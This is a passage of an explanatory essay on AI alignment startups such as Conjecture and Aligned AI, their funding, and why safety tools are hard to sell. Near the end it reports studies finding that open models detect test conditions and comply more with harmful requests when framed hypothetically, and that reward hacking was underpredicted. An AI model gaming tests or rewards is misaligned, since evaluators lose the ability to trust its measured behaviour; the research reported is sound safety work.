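The reader who defended Conjecture said that this work and a related project on the weights of language models had nevertheless led several independent researchers to change direction, and that about three people had produced such results in two weeks. In 2023, a team at Anthropic and a separate group that included Sharkey published larger studies that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models.

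By then Conjecture had stopped working on the subject. The two people behind janus left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers followed after the company turned to cognitive emulation. One of them, Sharkey, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. Conjecture had funded the early experiments but lost most of the people who could have built on them. Those researchers continued the work elsewhere, so the field lost less than the company did.

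### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's new programme started in late 2022, and Leahy and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour outlined it publicly in early 2023. They wanted to build systems whose reasoning people could follow from the beginning and whose limits people could predict. They had previously proposed to look inside a finished model and work out what it was doing. The new systems would not completely solve alignment, but the founders thought they were a more achievable step towards a solution.

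A bank could give an ordinary language model the documents from a loan application and ask for a decision. The model would produce an answer and, if asked, reasons, but the reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with how it reached the answer. A cognitive emulation would work more like a careful loan officer. It would check the applicant's income, compare it with existing debts, apply the bank's rule and record each step. If the decision was wrong, an employee could find the faulty step. The system would also be "bounded", meaning its designers could say in advance what it could not do. A bounded loan system should be unable to write computer viruses, however cleverly someone phrased the request.

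Conjecture's *Our Story* explains the aim with a comparison to the Wright brothers. While rivals worked on engines, the brothers concentrated on a glider that a pilot could control and land safely, so that an engine failure would lead to a slow descent instead of a fatal crash. Conjecture described language models as engines and said its own business was building "airplanes". It also made its own language models and was building cognitive emulation on top of them.

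The comparison becomes difficult if each step in the loan system is a call to a language model, because the opaque part is then smaller but still there. Recording a step doesn't stop the model from misreading a payslip. Many small steps can also produce a result nobody intended, as they do in large organisations. A designer can reduce both risks by keeping the steps narrow and adding checks between them, but the hard part of the proposal was showing that the whole system stays within its limits.

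People find human-like reasoning easier to understand and predict, but humans also lie, make mistakes and pursue power. A faithful emulation of human thought could therefore be easy to understand and still have bad aims. The boundaries would have to provide much of the safety, and the resemblance to human thought would mainly help people check those boundaries.

Conjecture published the goal of cognitive emulation and the general argument for it, but withheld the technical plan because it feared that others would use the ideas to build more powerful systems. Readers asked for a concrete research path, the strategic assumptions behind it and enough detail to judge whether it could work. According to the critique, Conjecture had answered none of these requests by June 2023. The critics thought the project looked extremely ambitious, and suggested that the company share details in confidence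 with a few trusted researchers if publication was too risky. Outsiders had even less to examine than they did with Aligned AI's CoinRun paper, which left out the algorithm but included test results.

### What Conjecture tried to sell

Conjecture planned to spend its first few months on infrastructure and models, then try several online subscription services and develop whichever proved popular. Leahy said the investors wanted progress more than profit at that stage. He also told Shimi's session that economic opportunities in AI were "falling from the sky like candy".

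Conjecture released Verbalize, an automatic transcription service for the general public, in early 2023. The critics found it easy to use but suspected that it was no more powerful than free software such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Several established companies, including Otter and Fireflies, already sold transcription. The critics also estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products by then. They did not think Verbalize had yet succeeded commercially, though it had been on sale for only a few months.

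Leahy had been right that the new models created many openings for products. But anyone could pursue them, and any competitor could use Whisper, a capable transcription model, for free. Verbalize also had little to do with alignment. Customer complaints about misspelt names would not help the company learn whether an advanced system will pursue the right goal, so Verbalize could help the research only by succeeding as an ordinary business.

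According to the critique, a more successful product might have left Conjecture with two bad options. If the company found a promising use for language models, a competitor could copy it and run it on a better model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself, which would add to the AI race, or buy access to another company's model and send its revenue to a company it considered dangerous.

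Cognitive emulation looked like a better fit between Conjecture's research and its business. Conjecture argued that large organisations wanted AI that behaved predictably, and that its systems would provide this. Built In's *Conjecture*, an undated company profile, lists 17 employees and says that the firm worked closely with leading enterprises to make them more efficient and productive, but it names none of these customers. Efficiency is a different selling point from control, and a buyer who mainly wants work done faster may not pay extra for a system that records and limits every step.

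In February 2024, a post for Conjecture's second anniversary still described its founding aim as making the future go well for everybody. That December, the company published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software", together with a "humanist" vision of AI. The new name emphasized imitating the human mind less and building something that engineers could specify and inspect more. It is probably also easier to explain to a company that buys software.

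### The 2023 critique and Conjecture's reply

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared in June 2023 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many alignment researchers post. Its anonymous authors included a technical safety researcher with more than four years of experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They said that signing it would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

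Readers could check the evidence for several of the charges. The critics thought Conjecture's public research was weak and that all of it combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a main conference. They thought the posts often left assumptions unstated, selected favourable evidence and did not follow up isolated observations. They considered Redwood's research better, although Redwood had a similar budget and had also hired many people with little machine learning experience.

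The defender replied that the comparison with conference papers was unfair. Conjecture had been unhappy with the slow pace of its first large interpretability project and had switched to sprints of about two weeks, each ending with a preliminary report. It was looking for one important result among many attempts, so most would lead nowhere. The critics accepted this strategy in principle, but asked when a team of 20 with $10 million should have something to show. A year is short for basic research, but the strategy also needs somebody to decide when it has failed. Outsiders saw only part of the evidence because of the secrecy policy.

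The critics also thought that Conjecture had hired too quickly. Startups usually stay small until they find a product people want, because a large team is harder to redirect. The critics applied the same reasoning to a research agenda and predicted that Conjecture would have to change direction again. The departures after the turn to cognitive emulation fit this argument fairly well, since the company had hired interpretability specialists and then stopped most of the work they had come to do.

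The critics complained that Conjecture had no clear plan for conflicts between profit and safety. As they understood it, the founders held most of the votes and venture investors owned about a third of the company. They suggested a "springing" arrangement, in which voting control would pass to an outside board if the company grew beyond a certain size or if very powerful AI seemed close. The company's purpose would then have depended less on the founders' good intentions.

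The most serious charge, that Conjecture described itself differently to different people, rests on anonymous sources. The critics reported that it stressed products to investors but safety research to the alignment community. They cited an unnamed safety researcher who recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products. They also used confidential accounts to claim that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing when it spoke to governments, and that its outreach was reducing goodwill among policymakers. They acknowledged that Conjecture could hardly answer such claims in substance when the details were secret.

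Former and current staff, also unnamed, told the defender that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. The critics replied with a narrower claim, that Leahy's pitch gave the impression of a company focused mainly on products, and said they were not alleging that he had hidden the safety mission. Outright concealment is unlikely, because the founding announcement named the investors and described both the alignment mission and the plan for products. The public record does not show what Leahy emphasised in private meetings.

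Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already acknowledged this publicly. But they objected that the critique dealt with outdated strategies and used private conversations in a form they could not rebut. They also claimed that most of it came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who advised on its grants. The critics denied this and said that more than 90% of the text came from public information and their own impressions. They removed two details that might have come from those discussions, however, and softened the tone of the section on Leahy.

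Conjecture's leaders thought the personal criticism came from a disagreement about strategy. The company had attacked the alignment community for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it replied to its critics that anyone who wanted to slow the AI race should push for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It offered a public debate, but the critics said they had no time for one. They shared some of Conjecture's worries about the large developers, but answered that other companies' faults did not excuse Conjecture's.

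### From building controlled AI to campaigning against superintelligence

Leahy had been active in politics for years while running the company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government. He also worked with the campaign group ControlAI to argue for halting the development of artificial general intelligence.

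He announced the end of Conjecture in a retrospective in March 2026 and became US director of ControlAI, where he had previously been an adviser. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states the group's position that governments can prevent the risk of extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI.

The move follows from the argument Conjecture's leaders made in 2023 that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the reasonable course for any organisation is to stop building one. A company that makes controllable AI can help bring that about only if its systems are good enough to draw customers and researchers away from the more dangerous kind. Conjecture never showed publicly that cognitive emulation could do this. A ban would not require a competitive product, but governments would have to agree to it.

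The closure does not prove that Conjecture's 2023 critics were right. They had said that growth slowed that year because the company could not raise enough money for its plans, and they expected it to struggle with products. They also predicted that commercial pressure might push it into building ever larger language models, but there is no sign that it did so on any significant scale. Leahy, who had once pledged to control the company, gave it up but remained concerned about extreme risks.

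### Elicit: from a nonprofit experiment to a research assistant

The critics thought cognitive emulation resembled process-based supervision, in which people check a system's steps and not only its results. Ought, a nonprofit research lab in California, had been working on a version of this idea for several years. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wanted to know whether people could break a difficult question into pieces small enough for someone to answer without understanding the whole. If they could, people might be able to supervise AI on problems too large for any one person to check.

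Ought first tested this with people in place of AI. In one experiment, programmers worked on the same puzzle one after another for about ten minutes each, with only the notes and code that earlier participants had left. Such experiments show which tasks people can still complete when the work is divided up. They also show that dividing the work takes extra time, because every newcomer spends part of the ten minutes working out what the previous person meant.

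Language models then became good enough to do some of the small steps, and Ought built Elicit, an assistant for people who read scientific papers. If a user asks whether a certain drug improves sleep, for example, Elicit searches for relevant studies, summarises them and puts details such as the dose and the number of participants into a table. The user can check entries against the original papers. In 2023 Elicit left the nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation led by Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, with a free service and paid subscriptions.

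Elicit's buyers want some of the same things as the alignment researchers who designed it. A medical researcher has to defend a literature review to colleagues, and needs to know why a study was left out or where a number came from. A system that shows its steps is worth more to this customer than one that only gives a conclusion. Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription service, had no such connection with the company's research, since a company with no interest in alignment would have built much the same product.

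The overlap is limited, because checking that a model copied the right dose from a paper is very different from supervising a system that may be trying to mislead its users. Subscribers also pay for speed and accuracy, so if a less transparent model produced better reviews, Elicit would have to choose between the product its customers preferred and the method Ought set out to develop. OpenAI and Google now offer general assistants that search for sources and write cited reports, so Elicit cannot assume researchers will wait while it works on transparency.

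Elicit kept a practical part of Ought's alignment idea, step-by-step work that a person can inspect, and found a market where that is useful today. Its customers care much less about whether the approach would still work for systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Encultured AI: from a game to health

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-founder Nick Hay announced Encultured AI in August 2022. They planned to make an online video game in which people and AI systems would share a virtual world. Researchers could use that world to test how AI behaves among humans.

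Unlike a laboratory test such as CoinRun, a game with a shared world has customs that players develop themselves, such as leaving a neighbour's garden alone even though the software lets anyone dig it up. An AI that had learned only the formal rules might destroy the garden to collect materials. Researchers could observe whether an AI noticed the custom, and nobody would suffer real harm if it did not.

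The plan was commercially attractive because players could pay for a testing ground that AI developers had little reason to finance. But people had to enjoy the game enough to keep playing it, and most new games fail to achieve that. Players may also behave differently in a game than in life. Many enjoy destroying a neighbour's house when the neighbour can rebuild it, so a system that adapted well to their customs might learn some behaviour that is unsuitable outside the game.

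Encultured later dropped the game and turned to healthcare. In 2024, Critch explained why he was working on health technology. He worried less about a single AI seizing power than about a gradual process in which automated companies increasingly serve one another and the economy stops providing what humans need to live. He saw healthcare as an industry whose work depends on human wellbeing, and thought strengthening it could help counter this trend.

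His argument is still about human survival, but it changes what the company contributes. The game was meant to give researchers evidence about AI behaviour, and any developer could have used the results. A health product can help patients directly, which is worth doing whatever one thinks about extreme risks. But it affects the danger Critch describes only if healthcare as a whole becomes a significant counterweight to other automated industries, and one small company can do little to make that happen. Customers also don't need to know or share the founders' reasons to buy the product.

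## Where the money came from

Aligned AI raised $730,000 from individual investors, and Conjecture raised about $10 million, mostly from well-known figures in the technology industry. These were small sums for AI companies, but an ordinary venture return on either would have required a firm worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Donors and governments also funded alignment research in these years without expecting their money back, but they attached their own conditions, and one of the newest and fastest-growing donors went bankrupt.

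### Individual investors

Angel investors risk their own money and answer to nobody else for the result. Some want a large profit, while others mainly want the project to exist and treat the investment as a donation they might get back.

Aligned AI's angels paid a high price for a company whose published results were a video-game experiment and a ranking of chatbots by gender bias. According to Kahn, the round valued the company at $24 million, so the investors together received about 3% of the shares. In *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an interview for EnSpire Oxford, the University of Oxford's entrepreneurship programme, Gorman said that she had otherwise relied on "bootstrapping", or building a company from its founders' resources and its own earnings, and that no grant or competition for the sector had helped. She found fewer funders around Oxford than in London or Silicon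 Valley, and said that some investors had made advances to her after expressing interest in investing.

McAleese (2023), in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, estimates that an employee costs a research organisation about twice their salary, including taxes, offices and computing. At that rate, the $730,000 would have lasted about a year with six employees earning $60,000 each.

Conjecture described its money as venture capital, but the backers it named at its launch were all individuals. They included Nat Friedman, a former GitHub chief executive, the investor Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, also invested, as did Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos cryptocurrency network, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

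Conjecture's critics assumed in 2023 that many of these investors had little interest in alignment and would press for profit. A reader who defended the company had heard from staff that it chose investors who understood its mission, but had not spoken to the investors either.

Conjecture's founders had kept control of the company in case its investors changed their minds. Leahy, the chief executive, wrote in comments under the launch announcement that the founders held a supermajority of the voting shares. He had the only seat on the board and would have a triple vote if it grew. He had also told investors that the founders never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public.

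Investors in that position cannot force a company to change direction, but they can decline to invest more. If Conjecture's 22 employees earned $100,000 on average, McAleese's rule implies a cost of $4.4 million a year, and $10 million would last a little over two years. Training large models could shorten that considerably. The critics reported that Conjecture tried to raise another round from investors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. This largely failed, and the company went back to ordinary venture investors.

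McAleese gives a higher figure of $25 million for Conjecture's venture funding, but he doesn't name a round that would account for the other $15 million, so $10 million is the safer figure.

### Why a venture fund needs large successes

Venture fund managers invest money from backers, often pension funds, universities and wealthy families, usually for about ten years. They buy stakes in companies in the first few years and are expected to sell them and pay the backers by the end. Most young companies fail or return little, so a few successes have to make up for the rest.

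Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all, and its backers expect to triple their money. Ten companies return nothing and seven return the original $5 million each. That brings in $35 million, so the remaining three must bring in $265 million, about 18 times what the fund paid for them. The managers cannot tell in advance which three will succeed, so they look for that potential in every company they back. Tripling money over ten years is a return of about 12% a year, which is not extravagant for a risky investment that the backers cannot easily withdraw.

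Even a tenfold return would be hard for a small alignment company to deliver. Aligned AI's angels would need $7.3 million for their 3%, so the whole company would have to be worth about $240 million. Later rounds would increase the required valuation, because each one creates new shares. If the company sold 20% of itself in each of three further rounds, the angels would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of their original percentage, and the company would have to be worth about $480 million.

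Conjecture did not announce a valuation, but its critics understood that venture investors owned about a third of it. If $10 million bought that third, the company was worth roughly $30 million.

| | Aligned AI (2023) | Conjecture (2022, rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $730,000 | $10 million |
| Investors' share | 3% | 33% |
| Value of the company | $24 million | $30 million |
| Value needed for a tenfold return | $240 million | $300 million |
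| The same, if later rounds halve the stake | $480 million | $600 million |

If a buyer pays ten times a company's yearly sales, a $480 million price requires $48 million in sales, or 480 customers paying $100,000 a year each.

A much smaller business could support good research. Forty such customers would bring in $4 million a year, enough by the same rule of thumb for a team of 20 on $100,000 salaries. But at ten times sales, the company would be worth $40 million. Investors who bought in at a $24 million valuation and whose stake was later halved would get back about 83 cents on the dollar, so a fund would count the company as a loss even if the founders considered it a lasting success.

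The fund's deadline is also a problem. If the managers invest in the third year, the company has about seven years to grow and find a buyer. A team that spends five of them on basic research has two left to build a large business. Some useful research also produces nothing to sell. A proof that a popular alignment method fails could save other researchers years of work. A donor might consider the money well spent, but a fund could not recover its investment.

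Founders who sell shares at a lower price reduce the value their company must reach to give investors the return they want. If Aligned AI had accepted a valuation of $6 million, the same $730,000 would have bought about 12% of the company. A tenfold return would then have required a value of $60 million, or $120 million if later rounds halved the investors' stake. Gorman and Armstrong would have given up four times as much of the company, but they would have had a better chance of reaching the target.

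Angel investors can ignore all this, since nobody makes them sell after ten years. But a company that spends its angel money before it has enough customers must usually go to venture funds, whose managers will do the calculation.

### The collapse of FTX

Donors looked like an alternative in early 2022. Ethan Perez questioned whether Conjecture needed products and gave FTX as an example of a donor, but Leahy replied that FTX's charitable fund had not existed when Conjecture was starting out.

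The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that its awards had reached $160 million by 1 September. Most of this went to causes other than AI safety, which McAleese estimates received about $32 million between February and August.

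FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned at about the same time in an open letter. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a summary of a New York Times report, stated that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million, which is close to McAleese's estimate for AI safety grants.

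Some organisations also had to worry about money they had already received. When a donor goes bankrupt, those handling the bankruptcy may try to recover recent gifts for the creditors. Jason Lilien, a lawyer quoted in Loeb's *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022), said that charities are vulnerable to such claims and that companies holding venture investments may be in a somewhat stronger position. A company gave its investor shares that the creditors may be able to sell, while a charity usually gave nothing comparable in return. In October 2023, FTX's new management asked a court for information about $6.5 million that the exchange had given to the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

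Bankman-Fried was a shareholder in Conjecture, so the company was probably on the safer side of this distinction. It had discussed its plans with the Future Fund that August, however, and lost a possible source of further money. The critics did not say how much the collapse contributed to the failure of its later funding round.

Most of the wider loss was money that people had been expecting. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes the fund supported. It quotes a post in which Wentworth wrote that, by July 2023, alignment grant-makers had gone from a shortage of good projects to a shortage of money within a month or two. One new programme, Lightspeed Grants, received about 600 applications for $5 million, or a little over $8,000 per applicant.

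Funding was hard to get for reasons besides FTX. The number of alignment researchers had grown quickly, and more of them were applying. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, was also short of people to assess applications. In September 2023, it had only one grant-maker working mainly on technical AI safety, so a good proposal could wait even when there was money to pay for it.

The size of the fall is uncertain. McAleese projected in 2023 that the main donors would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* questioned this projection because it seemed to underestimate Open Philanthropy's giving. In McAleese's later figures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's share of this rose from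 57% to 79%, so researchers came to depend more heavily on one donor.

The grant-makers in McAleese's estimate for 2024 gave a total of about $111 million, just over half of the $200 million a year that Leahy had said would change Conjecture's strategy.

### Funds set up for safety companies

Some investors responded by setting up venture funds for safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston describes one, the Safe AI Fund, which he founded to invest in young companies working on AI safety and security. He had previously been president of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives new companies a few months of training and a small investment in return for shares.

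Ralston expects AI safety to develop as cybersecurity did. Businesses buy protection against hackers because customers would not otherwise trust them with card details and private records. He values the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion. He thinks neither philanthropy nor regulation alone can get AI safety adopted widely enough, so investors must be able to make money from it.

The companies he names all address problems that a buyer might recognise today. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to prove where an AI model is running, which matters to a business that has to keep its data within one country. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against cyberattacks. None of these products is designed to make an AI system pursue the right goals. The fund has also invested in companies working on biological threats,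 identity checks and data centre security.

Ralston concedes that markets alone are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. He thinks those problems need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. The concession is persuasive because he is an investor with a commercial interest in claiming the opposite. His case that safety companies can become profitable, lasting businesses is weaker. He asks whether they can and answers, "They must", which explains why he hopes they will but is not evidence that they can. He reports no sales or returns, and does not say how much the fund invests in each company. A venture fund that began investing in the mid-2020s would not normally have a final result until the 2030s anyway.

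Specialist managers can judge technical claims that a general investor would have to take on trust, and they may know which customers to approach. They also tend to invest early, when shares are cheap. An investor who pays $100,000 for 2% of a company worth $5 million gets a tenfold return if the company's value reaches $50 million, or $100 million if later funding rounds halve the stake. That is much easier to reach than $480 million, but it still requires a substantial business. A fund could accept a lower return if its backers cared enough about safety to agree, but they would then be covering part of the cost as donors.

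### Grants from donors and governments

A donor does not need anyone to buy the organisation, so a grant can pay for work that will never have a customer. But most grants are much smaller than the sum Leahy wanted. According to McAleese, the median AI safety grant is about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture would have needed about 39 median-sized Open Philanthropy grants to match its $10 million. Open Philanthropy's average grant is much larger than its median, at $1.67 million, because a few organisations such as Redwood receive very large grants.

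The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Only universities and nonprofits in the United States could apply, so Aligned AI and Conjecture, as British companies, were ineligible.

The largest recent programme in Britain is the Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. On 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the project had over £27 million available. It had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round that summer. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

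If the first 60 projects received the whole £27 million, the average would be £450,000, or roughly $600,000. That is somewhat less than Aligned AI's angel round, but the researchers give up no shares and do not have to find a customer. If they spend two years on a method that fails and publish the reasons, they will still have done what they promised.

In return for its money, the government wants more public trust in AI. Ministers presented the project as a way to build that trust, because they consider the lack of it one of the main obstacles to using AI in business and public services. Research on systems that nobody has built yet serves this aim less directly than making today's systems more dependable, and only if officials are willing to look further ahead.

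OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project. These companies build or sell AI models and stand to benefit if outsiders find better ways to control those models. The project therefore depends partly on businesses whose products its researchers may criticise. The Safe AI Fund also backs the project, which fits Ralston's view that some of the necessary research will not attract investors.

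Grants are a good substitute for selling shares when the aim is to test whether an idea works. They are less suited to Gorman's aim of getting ordinary companies to use alignment methods. A two-year grant can start a service for those companies, but the service needs other funding after that.

### Why published totals disagree

Estimates of "AI safety funding" can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars for the same year. McAleese's $111 million for 2024 covers mainly grants for research on the risks of advanced AI. A reader of his overview had earlier estimated $189 million for that year, partly by including a British government taskforce and $30 million from AI developers. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) gives about $369 million for 2024 but counts only sales of shares in companies, so its total and McAleese's could both be right even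 if they don't overlap at all.

New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, counts $1.43 billion raised in 54 funding rounds between January 2024 and May 2026. The companies counted include Goodfire, which works on interpretability, WitnessAI, which monitors how businesses use AI, and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer, although people can prefer answers that are wrong or dangerous. Goodfire and LMArena each raised $150 million in 2026, together more than two-thirds of the $439 million counted for the first months of that year.

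Individual rounds are more informative than such a total, because they show how much a particular company raised and what it had to sell at the time. From the total alone, a founder with a new alignment method could easily conclude that investors are eager to pay for alignment.

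## Why safety is hard to sell

A startup can raise its first money on the promise of a method, but a venture fund then gives it only a few years to find paying customers. Alignment is harder to sell than most business software, partly because a company that buys protection against AI failures often gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Most of the harm can fall on other people

A company that counts only its own losses should pay at most e × p × L a year for a tool that prevents some of its AI system's serious failures. Here e is the share of those failures that the tool prevents, p is the chance of a failure in a given year, and L is the company's loss if one happens.

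In an invented example, a safety tool prevents half of all failures, and the chance of a failure is 1% a year. A failure would cost the company $2 million and other people $98 million.

- Value to the company: 0.5 × 0.01 × $2 million = $10,000 a year
- Value to everyone: 0.5 × 0.01 × $100 million = $500,000 a year

If the tool costs $100,000 a year to supply, it is worth five times its cost, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. Better technology would hardly help the seller, since even a perfect tool would be worth only $20,000 to this customer. The seller could charge much more only if the company had to bear more of the loss, for example because a court could make it pay.

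The formula is a simplification. A cautious company may pay more than its expected loss, as people do when they insure a house, and some managers care about harm to strangers. But a safety tool may also slow a system down or block harmless requests, which reduces what the buyer will pay for it.

Real figures for p and L are scarce. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, roughly 8% reported an AI-related incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on the same survey. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025.

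Suppose each incident costs $100,000, again an invented figure. A company with an 8% chance of one incident a year would pay up to $4,000 a year for a tool that prevented half of all incidents, while a company that has four incidents a year would pay up to $200,000. A seller should therefore look for customers who have already had incidents.

The organisations in McKinsey's survey recognised more risks than they were acting on. The gap was especially wide for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy, where much of the harm falls on outsiders such as authors and customers. The formula would predict this, although McKinsey attributes the gap to controls and tools that have not kept up with awareness.

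Catastrophic risk is the extreme case because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, its owners lose $1 billion, the same as if it had caused $1 billion in damage. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and a tool would prevent half of them, the firm would pay up to $500,000 a year for protection worth $500 million a year to society as a whole. If the disaster killed most people, there would be no courts to order compensation and no customers to switch to a competitor. The managers would lose their own lives too, but that is a tiny part of the total harm.

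There are no past AI catastrophes on record from which to estimate the probability of one, so a sceptical manager can assume it is zero and pay nothing for safety. A company that buys protection also remains exposed to everyone else's systems. If ten companies run equally dangerous models and only one buys protection, that company still faces most of the danger.

L includes the public relations and settlement costs that Gorman pointed to, and for ordinary failures these can be large enough to justify buying a safety tool. Other people are then protected without paying, provided that the same tool also works against the failures that would hurt them most. A tool that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may not stop a system from deceiving its operators.

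### Buyers cannot tell good protection from bad

A company willing to pay still has to find a tool that works. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example was the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

In Akerlof's model, the quality x of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so both would gain from the sale of any car. But buyers see only the price p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price drops, the owners of the better cars withdraw them and the average quality falls again, so no cars are sold at any price.

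The same can happen with AI safety tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tools on sale work and are worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, while the others do nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $50,000 a year. If a working tool costs $60,000 a year to supply, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Only useless tools remain, and once buyers realise this, they stop buying.

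Like buyers, sellers of alignment tools may not know how good the tools are, since nobody can yet observe how a method performs on much more capable systems. Akerlof showed that trade can continue when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain, because they can agree on a price based on expected quality. But a founder who spends an extra year making a tool more reliable then gets the same price as one who does not.

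Good tests would solve much of this, but current tests predict real-world behaviour poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world performance. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Some models also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 models that anyone can download and found that 24 detected test conditions better than chance. When the researchers framed requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. They also tested how framing affected responses to a standard set of harmful requests. Only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect, but in the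 worst case compliance rose by 30 percentage points. A good score still has some value, but Nayan and colleagues treat it as an optimistic upper limit on how safely a model will behave.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, measured how well standard tests predict a new model's behaviour. It first examined a common kind of test, which gives the model prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

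They then ran a test closer to real use. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For the same types of misbehaviour, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time.

Even this method made large errors. For one form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that its training rewards, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. It also works best with private conversations, which the developer has and an outside seller does not. Predictions from public collections of chats were weaker but still useful.

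Buyers cannot easily compare the models themselves either. According to Stanford HAI, almost all leading developers publish results on the same tests of capability, but few do so on common tests of safety and fairness. Of the seven models it compared, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one with published results on more than two of the safety and fairness tests. The others may still have been tested, because developers run many tests in-house. Some qualities are also hard to measure on a single scale; for example, a fairness score that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital.

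Akerlof also described ways that markets deal with hidden quality, including guarantees, which make the seller bear the cost of a failure. A small company can offer a guarantee only for losses it can afford. Aligned AI's whole angel round would not have covered a loss of $2 million.

A brand name helps because customers can stop buying a bad product, but they first have to notice that it is bad. If the yearly chance of a failure is 1%, a customer with a useless tool will wait 100 years on average to find out. An insurer with the records of 1,000 such customers would see about ten failures a year and learn much faster, which is one reason insurers matter to this market.

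Licences let a trusted body vouch for quality, as they do for doctors, but that body also needs reliable tests. Security firms have an easier task because they can break into a system while the buyer watches.

### The developers do much of the work themselves

The obvious customers for an alignment method are the companies that train the most capable models, but they already employ researchers to work on it. Much of the work happens during training, when the developer decides which answers to reward. A bank that rents the finished model has already paid for this work in the price, so it may have little reason to pay a second company for alignment.

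Developers also control what outsiders can do with their models. A startup can usually send text to a leading commercial model and read the answers, but it cannot inspect or change the model's internal numbers unless the developer allows it. This is enough access to build a filter around the model, but a method like Aligned AI's ACE, which changes the goal an agent learns, needs access to the training. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the startup has to test its product again. The developer can also add a similar feature to its own service at no extra charge.

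Outsiders have much more freedom with models whose weights they can download. Nayan and colleagues could study 37 of them, and a startup can retrain them for a customer.

Developers also give away some of their alignment work. Williams and colleagues described their procedure for predicting misbehaviour and showed how outsiders could try it with public chats. A startup that spent a year on a similar product would now have to compete with free instructions from OpenAI.

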